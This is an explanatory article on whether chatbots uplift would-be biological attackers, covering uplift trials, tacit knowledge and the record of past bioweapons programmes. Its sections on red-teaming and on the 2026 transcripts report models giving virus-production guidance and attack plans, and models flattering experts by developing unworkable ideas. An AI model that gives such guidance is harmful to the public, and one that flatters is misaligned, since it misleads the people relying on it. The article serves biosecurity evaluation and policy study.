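# Do large language models help people carry out biological attacks?

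## What uplift means and what a biological attack requires

Large language models, the best known of which are ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are computer programs that learn from enormous collections of text to answer questions, explain things and draw up plans in ordinary language. A model that can help a student through a biology course might also help someone deliberately make people ill by releasing a toxin or a pathogen (a disease-causing organism, such as a virus or bacterium). Since about 2023, biologists, security analysts and the companies that build the models have argued over whether that help adds much to what people can already find with a search engine.

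Some people think the models already raise the risk of an attack. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the studies published by then and concluded that the evidence did not support the popular concern. Anthropic switched on stronger safeguards for its Claude Opus 4 model because its tests could no longer rule out serious help. The company's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) calls this decision precautionary.

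Nobody has carried out an AI-enabled attack on the scale people fear, and Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* gives this as the reason well-informed people still disagree about how worried to be. Without such a case, people have to rely on studies, which differ in the model they test, the people they recruit and the task they set. Two studies can therefore reach opposite conclusions and both be correct, for example if one tested a 2023 chatbot and the other a 2025 one.

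People in this debate also use "AI" to mean both general language models and biological design tools, which are trained on biological data to do things like predict a protein's shape or propose a new protein. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, is the best-known design tool. Such tools can do things a chatbot cannot, but laypeople can make little sense of their output. Even the reporter who wrote the Transformer article, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, got lost in AlphaFold's public database. The distinction is blurring because general models can now operate specialised tools for users. It is unclear how much this helps novices, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than a hundred experts, found little research on it. The dispute over chatbots and would-be attackers concerns general models, and design tools are relevant only where a chatbot makes them accessible.

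### Uplift is a comparison

Uplift is the improvement in a person's performance caused by access to a model, measured against similar people without it. Researchers measure it with randomized trials, like those used to test drugs, because the same person can't attempt a task for the first time both with and without a model. They recruit similar people, randomly give some of them access to the model, and compare the two groups' performance. In most uplift trials, the group without the model is an internet-only control, whose members may use search engines and websites but no language model.

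Getting a chatbot to write something dangerous does not show uplift, because the reader might have found the same information in a library or might get no further after reading it. In one of the earliest studies, a 2023 classroom exercise by Soice and colleagues, small groups of students without scientific training questioned several chatbots. Soice and colleagues concluded that such models would make pandemic-class agents widely accessible. As Peppin and colleagues object, no group tried the same exercise with the internet alone.

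Expert-level answers from a model do not establish uplift. In an Amazon study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had non-experts write chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attack plans. By one of the study's measures, the model gave instructions at the level of an expert teacher across the domains. But the study confirmed a material gain over people who had only public tools in just one domain, the radiological. Someone who judged only the model's answers would have reported uplift in biology too.

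The comparison understates a model's usefulness if people in the control group also use chatbots. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for these evaluations, warns that they may do so at home after hours, and that a bonus for good results gives them a motive. Search engines now show AI-written summaries above their results, so an "internet-only" condition has to block part of the ordinary internet. The right baseline also depends on the decision being made. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what is already possible with other available tools, including other models, so a new model could give large uplift over a search engine and almost none over last year's chatbots.

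*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares how several organisations use the word "uplift" and finds that they contradict one another. RAND, a research institute, counts any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Security Institute ties uplift studies to harmful tasks and bad actors. OpenAI has used the term for the change from one model version to the next, with no human in the comparison. The paper also notes that giving people a model can have no effect or a negative one, since confident wrong advice can leave a beginner worse off than no advice.

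Researchers report the size of an effect in two ways. The risk ratio is the success rate with the model divided by the success rate without it. The difference is the rate with the model minus the rate without it, in percentage points. In one hypothetical trial, the model raises success from 2% to 4%, a risk ratio of 2 and a difference of 2 points. In another, it raises success from 40% to 60%, a risk ratio of 1.5 and a difference of 20 points. Among a thousand people who tried, the model would produce 20 extra successes in the first trial and 200 in the second. Either trial can look like the more worrying one if only one figure is reported, so readers need both figures or, better still, the two rates they come from.

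Ratios are also unstable when few people succeed, and they cannot be computed when nobody in the control group does. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which ten employees without laboratory experience attempted a harmless three-day task. On the first attempt, one of the five people with only the internet finished, compared with three of the five who also had a model, which gives a risk ratio of 3. If one more person in the control group had finished, the ratio would have been 1.5.

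### What an attacker needs

Someone who intends to do harm with a biological agent must plan the attack, acquire materials, produce the agent and deliver it. Failure at any stage stops the attack, so help with one stage does not raise the chance that the attack succeeds by the same amount.

An attacker needs more than information to get through those stages, and might lack any of three things. The first is explicit knowledge, which people can write down and pass on as text. Language models are best suited to supplying this kind of knowledge. Much of it is already on the internet, but it is scattered and mixed with errors, and a novice may not know what to search for. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, told Transformer that there is a stark difference between typing one question and getting a synthesis, and "trying and probably failing to search for the pieces yourself".

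Tacit knowledge is know-how that people gain from practice or a teacher and find hard to put into words. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) follows earlier researchers in dividing it into three kinds. "Weak" tacit knowledge is judgement that someone could write down but usually has not, "somatic" knowledge is muscle memory, and "communal" knowledge belongs to a team that works together. The paper also sorts laboratory skills by how long people take to learn them, from simple manual techniques (days, under supervision) to diagnosing failures that no manual covers (years). How much of this knowledge an attacker needs is disputed.

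A model might spell out weak tacit knowledge if enough practitioners have mentioned it in the model's training text, but it cannot give anyone manual skill. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, with questions whose answers are obscure to anyone outside the field. The test is sensible, but it can cover only weak tacit knowledge, because the answers have to be put into words.

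The third requirement is operational capacity: the skill, materials, equipment, time, money and organisation to carry out a plan. The cult Aum Shinrikyo had enough to make a chemical weapon, sarin, and attack the Tokyo subway with it in 1995. The attack killed 14 people, far fewer than it might have, because the cult handled the release badly. Götting says that researchers understand this operational side less well than the laboratory side, and most evaluations concentrate on the laboratory side.

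What an attacker lacks depends on who the attacker is. A novice has little or no hands-on experience in a biology laboratory and may lack everything on the list. A trained biologist has a degree and some laboratory experience, though perhaps in an unrelated specialty, while an expert has worked in the relevant field. An organised group can pool skills and money, and a state can add proper laboratories, staff and legal cover. A model that acts as a patient tutor might help a novice a great deal but not help an expert at all. The expert might gain more from a model that acts as a fast research assistant.

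Developers are vague about which of these people they have in mind. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, collected every description of a possible attacker from twelve developers' safety policies. OpenAI's "novice" is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Anthropic's policy refers to people with, for example, an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. The policies of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no actor at all. Trials differ just as much in whom they recruit. In the biology part of the Amazon study, Gupta and colleagues accepted people who had passed at least one college-level course in the life sciences but had not completed a degree in them. The Los Alamos volunteers had never worked in a wet lab, where people handle real biological material, but they did work at a national weapons laboratory. A finding that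 novices gained nothing and a finding that novices gained a lot can therefore be about different kinds of people.

### The ladder of evidence

Evidence on uplift comes in four main forms, which can be roughly ordered by how closely they resemble a real attack. The closer ones cost more money, take more time or give less certain results.

Benchmarks are at the bottom. They are fixed sets of questions or tasks on which developers score models, often alongside human experts. They are cheap, and a developer can run them on every new model. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* reports that on OpenAI's test of tacit knowledge, every model beat the 63% scored by a strong individual PhD scientist, but none beat the 80% that experts reached by consensus. Benchmarks don't test how well a person can use the model. A novice may ask the wrong question, misread a correct answer or fail to spot a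 wrong one.

Some trials test how well people can plan an attack with a model's help. In those that Anthropic describes, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some with Claude and some with only the internet, and biodefence experts graded the results. The groups with the newest models scored much higher and made fewer critical errors. Because these trials assess only written plans, Anthropic notes that they leave out tacit knowledge, access to materials, and whether a real attacker would persist.

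In a laboratory trial, participants do the physical work themselves. The largest so far, which the research group Active Site ran in 2025, followed 153 novices for eight weeks and found no significant difference in overall success between those with models and those with the internet alone. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the transcripts and found that the models had often given wrong advice, including on a step that participants did entirely on a computer. A null result can therefore mean that text does not help novices who lack hand skills, or only that the models' text was wrong. Laboratory trials also remove obstacles that an attacker would face, since the organisers provide a working laboratory and nobody has to hide. The trials are also slow, so the models tested are old by the time the results are published.

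Observed misuse is the most direct evidence, and the only kind that involves people who may actually intend harm. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had blocked users whose research could have led to biological weapons (Ortutay 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*). Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* reports five such cases. In one, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, and Anthropic judged, without a control group, that the model had given only limited uplift. The company's filters had also restricted the researcher to weaker models, and the work had legitimate uses as well as dangerous ones. Indian police have investigated an alleged plot in which the suspects consulted chatbots about a toxin, but Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri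 periculoase* says it is unclear whether the answers helped them. Companies can report only the misuse they detect on their own services, and nobody monitors models that users download and run on their own computers.

In expert red-teaming, specialists play the attacker and probe a model for dangerous abilities. The method is somewhere between a benchmark and a trial. It can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but without a comparison group it cannot measure how much that ability adds to what an attacker could do without the model.

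### Harmless stand-ins and withheld results

No rung below observed misuse can involve making a dangerous agent, because such a study would endanger the participants and everyone nearby. It might also break national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that even publishing a study of AI help with weapons carries legal risk. Researchers therefore use safer tasks that call for similar skills, such as growing low-risk bacteria.

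A suitable stand-in task is hard to choose. Romero-Severson and colleagues at Los Alamos say that, above all, it must be harmless even if a beginner gets it wrong. It should also resemble what an attacker would have to do, and it must be hard enough that almost nobody manages it without the model, because if the control group succeeds anyway, the model can't improve the results much. Their own task was too easy, since volunteers without a model mostly coped, though staff had helped anyone who got stuck. Anthropic had the same problem in a 2024 pilot with eight people, where it saw no uplift and everyone did surprisingly well. The company took this as a hint that tacit knowledge may be less of an obstacle than many suppose. That is possible, but the tasks were basic, and harder ones might have produced a different result. The Los Alamos team doubts that anyone will find a task both hard enough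 and realistic enough without an immense investment in trial runs. It suggests starting with a realistic task and adding obstacles, such as a tight time limit.

Secrecy also limits the evidence. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted that key evidence about malicious actors, the technical problems that hold them up and the safety tests is kept confidential to prevent misuse. This is reasonable, since a full account of where novices fail and how a model helped them could help someone plan an attack. But it means outsiders can neither confirm nor refute a developer's claims. Developers' reports also often omit details of method that are not dangerous, such as how the testers defined a novice. Gupta and colleagues cite a finding that no single model report met all the criteria of the *STREAM (ChemBio)* standard.

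## The case that language models already raise the risk

Very few people have both wanted to kill large numbers of strangers and known how to do it with a disease. People who think language models already raise the risk of a biological attack argue that models can give expert help to someone who has the wish but lacks the skill, so more people become able to try. Because a successful attack could kill millions, even a small rise in its probability would matter.

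Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes the argument most fully in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay he published in January 2026. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has made a similar case since 2023. He co-founded SecureBio, which built a virology test with the Center for AI Safety; both are non-profits. *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, an article about the test in AI Frontiers, says that long training and restricted access to pathogens have kept the number of capable people small, and that AI now risks turning "amateurs into capable threat actors". Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's MI5, has also warned that AI could make it easier for terrorists to get biological weapons, Digi24 reports.

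*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that the Institute for Security and Technology surveyed over a hundred national security specialists. Seventy per cent said that AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will do so within two to three years. That figure combines two answers, so it doesn't show how many think the risk has already risen.

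### Skill and the wish to kill

Amodei argues that mass killing takes both motive and ability, and that the two may be negatively correlated. Someone able to release a plague today is probably a resourceful molecular biologist with a doctorate, a promising career and a lot to lose. A "disturbed loner" who wants to kill usually lacks the discipline to get that training. Amodei takes the idea from an essay that Bill Joy wrote 25 years ago, which warned that new technologies, including genetics, would put mass destruction within reach of small groups.

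There have been exceptions. Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher, seems to have sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. A member of Aum Shinrikyo with university training in virology tried to produce biological agents and failed. Amodei points out that neither of them used a contagious agent, and he thinks even they couldn't make or obtain one.

The record fits his account. Transformer notes that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine every year, yet the 2001 anthrax letters remain the deadliest biological attack in modern US history. People with the skill to carry out such an attack evidently almost never want to. But the figures would be the same if hardly anyone, skilled or unskilled, wanted to use disease as a weapon, and then giving more people the skill would add few attackers.

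One objection to the negative correlation is that many terrorists are fairly well educated. Amodei answers that this is a selection effect. If only able people can succeed, the attackers we know about will be able people, whatever the pattern among everyone who wants to attack. He predicts that less able people would start to try if attacks took less skill, as they already do with crimes that need little, such as school shootings. His answer is sound, but it also means that the history of successful attacks can't confirm the correlation he proposes.

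Amodei thinks the best objection, which he rarely hears, is that bad actors might not use the help even if it worked. A disease may infect the attacker and is hard to aim at particular people, and producing it would take months of patience. Violent people also tend to copy one another. Serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s and mass shootings became common later, though no new technology explains the change. Amodei calls this "very flimsy protection" because the kinds of violence people copy can change again, and ideological terrorists such as the 9/11 hijackers have been willing to prepare for a long time.

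There is some evidence that organised militants use chatbots. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes University of Cambridge research that found Boko Haram fighters had used several, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, for combat operations, weapons engineering and propaganda. None of the uses the article describes involved biology. The finding weakens the argument that such groups wouldn't think to ask a model, but it doesn't show that they would choose a biological weapon.

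### The classroom exercise of 2023

The idea that language models could supply the missing skill took shape in 2023. That June, Sandbrink's *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* described a world in which most people could not obtain biological agents and only a few could cause large-scale harm. He argued that language models would make existing capabilities available to more people.

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023), published the same month, described the exercise that made the worry widely known. Esvelt devised it for an MIT course called "Safeguarding the Future". Non-scientist students and instructors, none with graduate-level scientific training, split into three groups of three or four. Each group had one computer and a choice of chatbots that included GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. They had an hour to get the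 chatbots to guide them through conceiving, designing and acquiring an agent that could cause a pandemic.

By the end of the hour, the chatbots had suggested four viruses, explained in outline how scientists produce them and pointed the groups to published methods. Soice and colleagues judged that an expert would have chosen the same methods. They concluded that once scientists have credibly identified agents able to cause a pandemic, models will make those agents accessible to many people, including some who have never worked in a laboratory.

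Soice and colleagues wrote that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through reliably causing a pandemic, mainly because too little was publicly known about which agents would work. They wrote that one of the four viruses would certainly start a pandemic if released, but that non-scientists could not make it. They thought the other three were unlikely to start one even if released deliberately, which was one reason they felt able to publish. So they were warning about what would follow a future scientific discovery, and people who cite the exercise as proof of a present danger omit that condition.

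The exercise also had no control group, so nobody knows how much of the material the groups would have found with a search engine alone. The students could use search engines on their own devices during it. Soice and colleagues disclosed these limits and called the work a qualitative classroom exercise, without repeated prompts or detailed records. They based the paper on what each group reported at the end.

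Soice and colleagues wrote that the published instructions were so detailed that a chatbot hardly needed to walk anyone through them. If so, the chatbots mainly helped by finding and selecting the instructions. That could be a large help to a beginner who doesn't know what to search for, or a small one if a few hours of searching would find the same instructions. The students never tried to follow the instructions, so the exercise doesn't show whether they could have.

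A follow-up by Gopal, Esvelt and others had the same gap. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) checked several claims about the dangers of openly released models for evidence of marginal risk. It found that the follow-up did not compare the model with information already on the internet or analyse how a lone attacker would proceed without a model.

Esvelt also helped prepare a demonstration for the White House in 2023. He asked ChatGPT how to assemble a dangerous pathogen and got accurate instructions, then put the unassembled components into test tubes, which a colleague took to a meeting on biological risks. The demonstration got officials' attention. But Esvelt is a professional genetic engineer, so it can't show how far someone without his training would have got.

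### Help that goes beyond a search engine

Amodei's own account of what models add relies more on their ability to guide someone through a task than on their ability to find documents. He compares a model to a technical support worker who helps someone fix a computer by hearing what went wrong each time and suggesting what to try next. He fears that a model could guide a person of average ability through a complicated biological process in this way over weeks or months. A beginner whose experiment fails can't get this kind of help from a published method.

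Amodei also says that sceptics have had to abandon their first objection. In 2023 they said that everything a model could offer was on Google. He replies that Google never had certain key steps or much of the practical know-how, and that by the end of that year models were giving information on some steps that Google could not. Sceptics then said that models could not help with the whole process. By mid-2025, he writes, Anthropic's measurements suggested that models gave substantial uplift in several relevant areas, "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success".

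This is the most specific claim anyone on this side makes, but Amodei gives a ratio without the success rates behind it, so readers can't tell how large the gain is. He thinks models are probably approaching the point where, without safeguards, they could help someone with a degree in science or engineering, but not in biology, to produce a weapon. Anthropic does put safeguards on its models, and the estimate describes what a model could do without them. Amodei does not claim that models can already take a beginner through the whole process.

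### Brent and McKelvey's criticism of safety tests

Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey of RAND argue that the tests themselves have made models look safer than they are. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (December 2025; preprint June 2025), they say that safety assessments rely on two bad assumptions. The first is that making a biological weapon requires tacit knowledge that a model can't pass on. They dispute this partly with a case study of a Norwegian extremist who built a bomb without scientific training. The second is that existing benchmarks capture the help that matters. In the preprint, they say that the benchmarks overlook how AI can help both skilled and unskilled people.

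An assessor who assumes that a beginner will fail for lack of hands-on skill can call the risk low even when a model gives excellent instructions. If that assumption is wrong, a reassuring test result is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

Brent and McKelvey therefore broke a technical project down into "elements of success", which are things a person has to get right and a model could explain in words, such as obtaining materials and carrying out procedures. They then held long conversations with three models from 2024 (Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) about producing a known human virus in the laboratory. They chose this task because its steps also apply to other viruses.

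Brent and McKelvey report that all three models gave accurate instructions and guidance. They conclude that models are "already capable of guiding motivated users to develop biological weapons". *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary by a University of Virginia author, says Brent and McKelvey also expect the guidance to extend to other examples and to increase the number of people who can do complicated biological work.

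The conversations are good evidence that models can describe the necessary steps, but they are not enough to support the conclusion about motivated users. Brent and McKelvey knew enough to judge whether an answer was accurate, and a beginner may not. They report no trial in which someone followed the guidance in a laboratory. Producing a virus is also only one stage of an attack.

Brent and McKelvey set out to rebut claims that current models pose little risk, which Peppin and colleagues had concluded in 2024. Brent and McKelvey showed that a model's guidance can be correct, but Peppin and colleagues wanted evidence that a model adds something to what people can already find on the internet, so both conclusions could be true of the same model.

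Brent and McKelvey want developers to adopt benchmarks built around their elements of success, but they doubt that better tests will be enough. They concede in the June preprint that it may already be too late for new benchmarks to be useful.

### The transcripts of April 2026

In April 2026 the New York Times published an investigation based on more than a dozen chatbot conversations that scientists had shared with its reporters. The Times withheld the most dangerous details. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) reprints the investigation in full.

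David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who has advised the US government on biological threats, tested an unreleased chatbot for the company that made it. He said it explained how to make a known pathogen harder to treat and then laid out a plan for an attack. He was shaken that it was "answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". The company added some safeguards after his tests, but he considered them insufficient. A confidentiality agreement prevented him from naming the company.

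Esvelt supplied conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude about harmful agents and how to use them. Another scientist, who asked the newspaper not to name him, had prompted a Google research tool for instructions on making a virus and received 8,000 words. He said the instructions contained errors but could still have significantly helped someone with bad intentions.

The reporters showed the transcripts to seven outside experts in virology and biosecurity. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security found some of the suggested strategies "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine a plan. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai, doubted that an amateur could build a virus but was concerned about what experienced people could do. Kuhn and Palacios were worried mainly about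 people who already have training, not the untrained people that Amodei's argument is mostly about.

All three companies said the conversations did not give enough detail for someone to cause harm. Google said its biologists had reviewed Gemini's answers, which came from an earlier model, and found them publicly available and harmless. OpenAI said one of ChatGPT's answers did not meaningfully increase anyone's ability to do damage. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, said there was "an enormous difference" between plausible text and what someone would need to act.

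These replies are reasonable, but they don't settle much, because information can be public and still be hard for a beginner to find or put together. Google also said that its newest models would refuse the "more serious" requests, including the one for virus instructions. Google evidently saw some reason to stop answering, though a company may refuse harmless requests out of caution, as Anthropic admits it sometimes does.

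### What expert testimony can show

An expert who questions a model can show that it will produce a certain kind of answer, and can judge whether the answer is accurate and how it compares with what specialists know. Relman's surprise is some evidence that the model did more than repeat his questions back to him, because it raised points he had missed. A single transcript is also enough to disprove a company's claim that its model always refuses.

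The scientists' conversations can't show how much a model helps people who aren't experts. An expert asks better questions than a beginner and notices when an answer is wrong. The scientists presumably shared the conversations that alarmed them most, and readers don't know how many dull or useless ones they left out. No one tried to do the same work from books and websites for comparison. Because the newspaper rightly withheld the details, outsiders can't check the experts' judgements or the companies' denials.

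The people giving this testimony also have interests at stake. Esvelt has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI, and in *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (2025) he discloses his work with Anthropic and his role at SecureBio, which evaluates models for these risks. Amodei runs a company that sells the technology he warns about. These interests don't make them wrong, and people who study a danger closely often end up working for the companies that create it. But the companies have an interest in their denials too, which is a reason to want evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's authority.

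The same caution applies to predictions. Jason Hausenloy, policy lead at the Center for AI Safety, told The Irish Times in September 2026 that his organisation was anticipating, among other possibilities, a "real societal-scale bioweapon incident in the next year". He gave no probability. That month Anthropic published its report on the suspicious biological research it had blocked. Bettelheim and Owens quote the company as saying that the cases were not evidence of imminent threats "currently uplifted by Claude". Amodei thinks attacks are unlikely to happen as soon as they become possible, but he worries about the total risk across millions of people over several years.

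### Small probabilities and very large harms

The last part of the argument is that even a very unlikely danger can justify expensive precautions. In an invented example, the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people is 1 in 1,000, and models raise it to 2 in 1,000. The expected toll then rises from 1,000 deaths a year to 2,000, even though almost every year passes without such an attack.

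Pathogens suit this reasoning because, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out, they can copy themselves and spread around the world, while most weapons harm only the people near them. But the arithmetic holds only if the attacks that become more likely are the same kind that could cause the large death toll. The experts whom Digi24 cites expect people without scientific training to try existing pathogens and toxins, and toxins do not spread from person to person. If models mostly help beginners with attacks of that kind, the number of attempts could rise considerably with little change in the chance of a pandemic. The million-death figure applies only if models also help with the far harder work of making something that spreads.

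Dozens of experts told the New York Times that AI was one of several recent advances that have meaningfully increased the risk. The others include protocols posted online, synthetic genetic material that companies sell directly to customers, and private laboratories that take on outside work. So even if the overall danger has grown since 2020, we can't tell from that alone how much chatbots contributed.

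### What researchers would have to measure

The historical record shows that skilled attackers are rare, and hardly anyone disputes that a pandemic could kill millions. Nobody knows how many people would attempt an attack if they could, and no experiment on volunteers will reveal it. But researchers can test the claims about the models in uplift trials, which would also supply the success rates missing from Amodei's "doubling or tripling".

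His comparison with technical support most needs testing, because that kind of help is what separates a model from a very good library. The comparison assumes that the model corrects more mistakes than it introduces. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that Anthropic's own evaluators found its models overconfident and inclined to flatter. When experts proposed an unworkable idea, the model often developed it further instead of suggesting another. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who has interviewed veterans of Cold War weapons programmes, argues that people who need a model's help won't know when its advice is bad. Experts can find the errors by reading a transcript, but finding out whether beginners would recover from them requires watching beginners do the work.

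## The case that language models add little so far

People who doubt that language models have raised the risk much argue that most of what a chatbot can tell an attacker was already public, and that attackers have usually failed for reasons other than a lack of information. *Propaganda or Science*, a critique posted on an internet forum in November 2023, turned these points into two tests for any warning about models. Under its "principle of substitution", a model adds danger only if people can't easily get the same information elsewhere. Under its "blocker principle", the lack of that information must also be a serious obstacle. The critique compares this to atomic bombs, where the physics is in textbooks but refined uranium is hard to get, so governments can control the uranium without restricting the textbooks.

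Another argument in the critique is that if knowledge makes up only 0.1% of the difficulty of making a biological weapon, a model can remove only that 0.1%. This calculation is misleading, because lacking one small piece of knowledge can delay a whole project. The tests themselves are sensible, though. The sceptics have much better evidence that information isn't the main obstacle than that models add no information.

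### Information that was already public

Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) accepted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that chatbots may make dangerous knowledge easier for non-experts to reach, but said that much, if not all, of it was already available online to anyone with "above average search capabilities". The US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology said in January 2024 that models did not significantly increase the risk because they provided no information beyond what was already online (quoted in Peppin and colleagues).

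"Above average" leaves out roughly half of all people, who search no better than average. A chatbot also does more than find documents. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, said in September 2026 that a chatbot can offer a malicious user much more than an ordinary web search, because it will answer any number of follow-up questions and help with problems as they come up. The Greek news site Enikos reported his remarks in an article about a New York Times analysis. His point is similar to Amodei's comparison with technical support.

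The fact that information is public doesn't show that models add little, so sceptics also have to show that someone who has had it clearly explained to them would still be unable to do the work.

### Tacit knowledge

*Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* credits Michael Polanyi with the idea that scientists know more than they can write down. He argued in 1966 that science advances partly through know-how that researchers absorb from practice and tradition. The economist Friedrich Hayek had made a similar point about markets in 1945, arguing that buyers and sellers act on local knowledge that they often can't put fully into words.

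In the 1980s and 1990s, physicists in Moscow reported measurements of the quality of sapphire, a candidate material for mirrors in gravitational-wave detectors. Laboratories in the United States and Britain could not reproduce the results, and the two sides came to distrust each other. *A little knowledge*, a 2014 Nature editorial, discusses the dispute as an example of expertise that people pass on through direct contact, though it calls the significance of such expertise "moot". Everyone involved was a professional physicist, so a lack of training can't explain why the Western laboratories failed.

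Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley applied the idea to weapons in her 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons*, for which she interviewed former weapons scientists in the United States, Russia and Kazakhstan. She thinks analysts misjudge biological weapons because they have nuclear weapons in mind. The main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon comes at the start, when a state has to produce the fissile material. Pathogens exist in nature and laboratory equipment has civilian uses, so analysts find no similar early obstacle and conclude that biological weapons are cheap and easy to make.

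In her account, the obstacle comes later, when people try to use what they have acquired. Living organisms change and react to how people handle them, so a team needs a long period of trial and error to learn to work with one. What the team learns may not apply to the next organism. Each increase in quantity beyond a laboratory sample brings new problems, which even drug companies with legal laboratories and experienced staff regularly encounter.

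Written instructions help less than an outsider would expect, because they contain only a small part of what a laboratory's scientists know. They adjust an experiment as they go and don't always record the change, because they are short of time or don't realise it mattered. A reader has to fill these gaps with judgement, and preferably with help from the people who wrote the instructions. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says even experts cannot count on reproducing a result from documents alone. She calls the chance that an untrained person could produce a biological weapon from public material "very slim".

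Her book is also about organisation. In a large project, each specialist knows only one part, so the work depends on people talking to and correcting one another, and staying long enough to pass on what they have learned. Secrecy makes this harder, because a group that separates its members to avoid detection also stops them from learning from each other.

In *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos (2014) of King's College London asked why policymakers paid so little attention to these findings. They drew on years of attending meetings on biosecurity and on synthetic biology, the branch of biology that tries to make organisms easier to engineer, and searched the policy literature since 1999. They list six influential reports, none of which contains the term "tacit knowledge". An article on tacit knowledge by Jonathan Tucker, a prominent weapons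 expert, had five citations, while an earlier article of his that did not mention it had 96.

Marris and colleagues believe that organisations avoided discussing tacit knowledge because it was inconvenient. Synthetic biologists were promising to reduce the need for craft skill, and biosecurity organisations had an interest in having a threat to manage. This may explain why the reports left tacit knowledge out, but it doesn't show how large the danger was, since a threat can be real even if an organisation has an interest in it.

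They also object to the assumption that a laboratory discovery leads smoothly to a weapon. Research, small-scale production, large-scale production and testing each need different people, and somebody has to get them to cooperate. A chatbot that explains the research well therefore helps with only part of the problem.

### Programmes with money and scientists

Information and equipment do not seem to be enough. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's figures for five programmes suggest that states with both did not succeed easily.

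| Programme | Time and money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | About 60 years, an estimated $35 billion | Bombs containing several long-known agents; work on engineered pathogens remained exploratory |
| United States | 27 years, about $700 million | A small arsenal with half a dozen agents |
| Iraq | 20 years, over $80 million in the last five | Ineffective bombs |
| South Africa | 12 years, over $30 million | Only poisons for assassination |
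| Aum Shinrikyo | 6 years, about $10 million | Failure at every stage |

The Soviet programme was the largest and longest of these. It involved thousands of people at hundreds of facilities, and managers had to coordinate specialists who each held a piece of the necessary knowledge. Contamination caused repeated delays and failures, as it did in the American programme. For its last two decades, the programme's main aim was to engineer new pathogens, but according to the evidence Ben Ouagrham-Gormley cites, that work did not get past the exploratory phase.

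This record is strong evidence against the idea that biological weapons are cheap and easy, but weaker evidence about what terrorists could do. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley compares each programme's results with its spending. The Soviet Union did badly by that standard, but it did load bombs with working agents. An army also wants weapons that it can store, aim and rely on, whereas a terrorist might settle for something much cruder. The Soviet disappointments show that a sophisticated arsenal is hard to build, but not how hard it is to cause one serious outbreak.

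Aum Shinrikyo more closely resembles the attackers people fear today. The cult had money, a trained virologist and several years to work, yet it failed with biological weapons and succeeded in making sarin. A lack of money or determination doesn't easily explain this difference, which suggests that biology was harder for the cult than chemistry. However, this evidence comes from a single, badly run group.

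Lentzos and colleagues argue that if biological weapons were simple to make, more states and terrorist groups would have succeeded. They describe biological attacks by non-state groups as rare and basic, citing a cult that contaminated restaurant salad bars. Inglesby points out that nobody knows how many plots failed, how many the authorities prevented, or how many the plotters abandoned because the work was too difficult. Without those numbers, no one can calculate a failure rate. If many would-be attackers gave up at the planning stage, a model that helped with planning could matter more than one would expect from the known cases.

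### The bomb-maker who taught himself

Brent and McKelvey reply to the tacit-knowledge argument with the case of Anders Breivik, the Norwegian extremist who made a bomb in 2011. As *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* summarises it, Breivik had no formal scientific training and relied heavily on what he found online, yet he obtained what he needed, carried out difficult chemical syntheses and assembled a working device. His notes show that written instructions were not enough. Without a teacher, he had to choose between alternatives to suit his circumstances and repeatedly work out why something had gone wrong.

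Brent and McKelvey say his chemistry was easily more complex than the laboratory manipulations scientists use when working with animal viruses. They cite his case to dispute the assumption that biological weapons require tacit knowledge. They argue that once someone has put know-how into words, it is no longer tacit and a model can pass it on.

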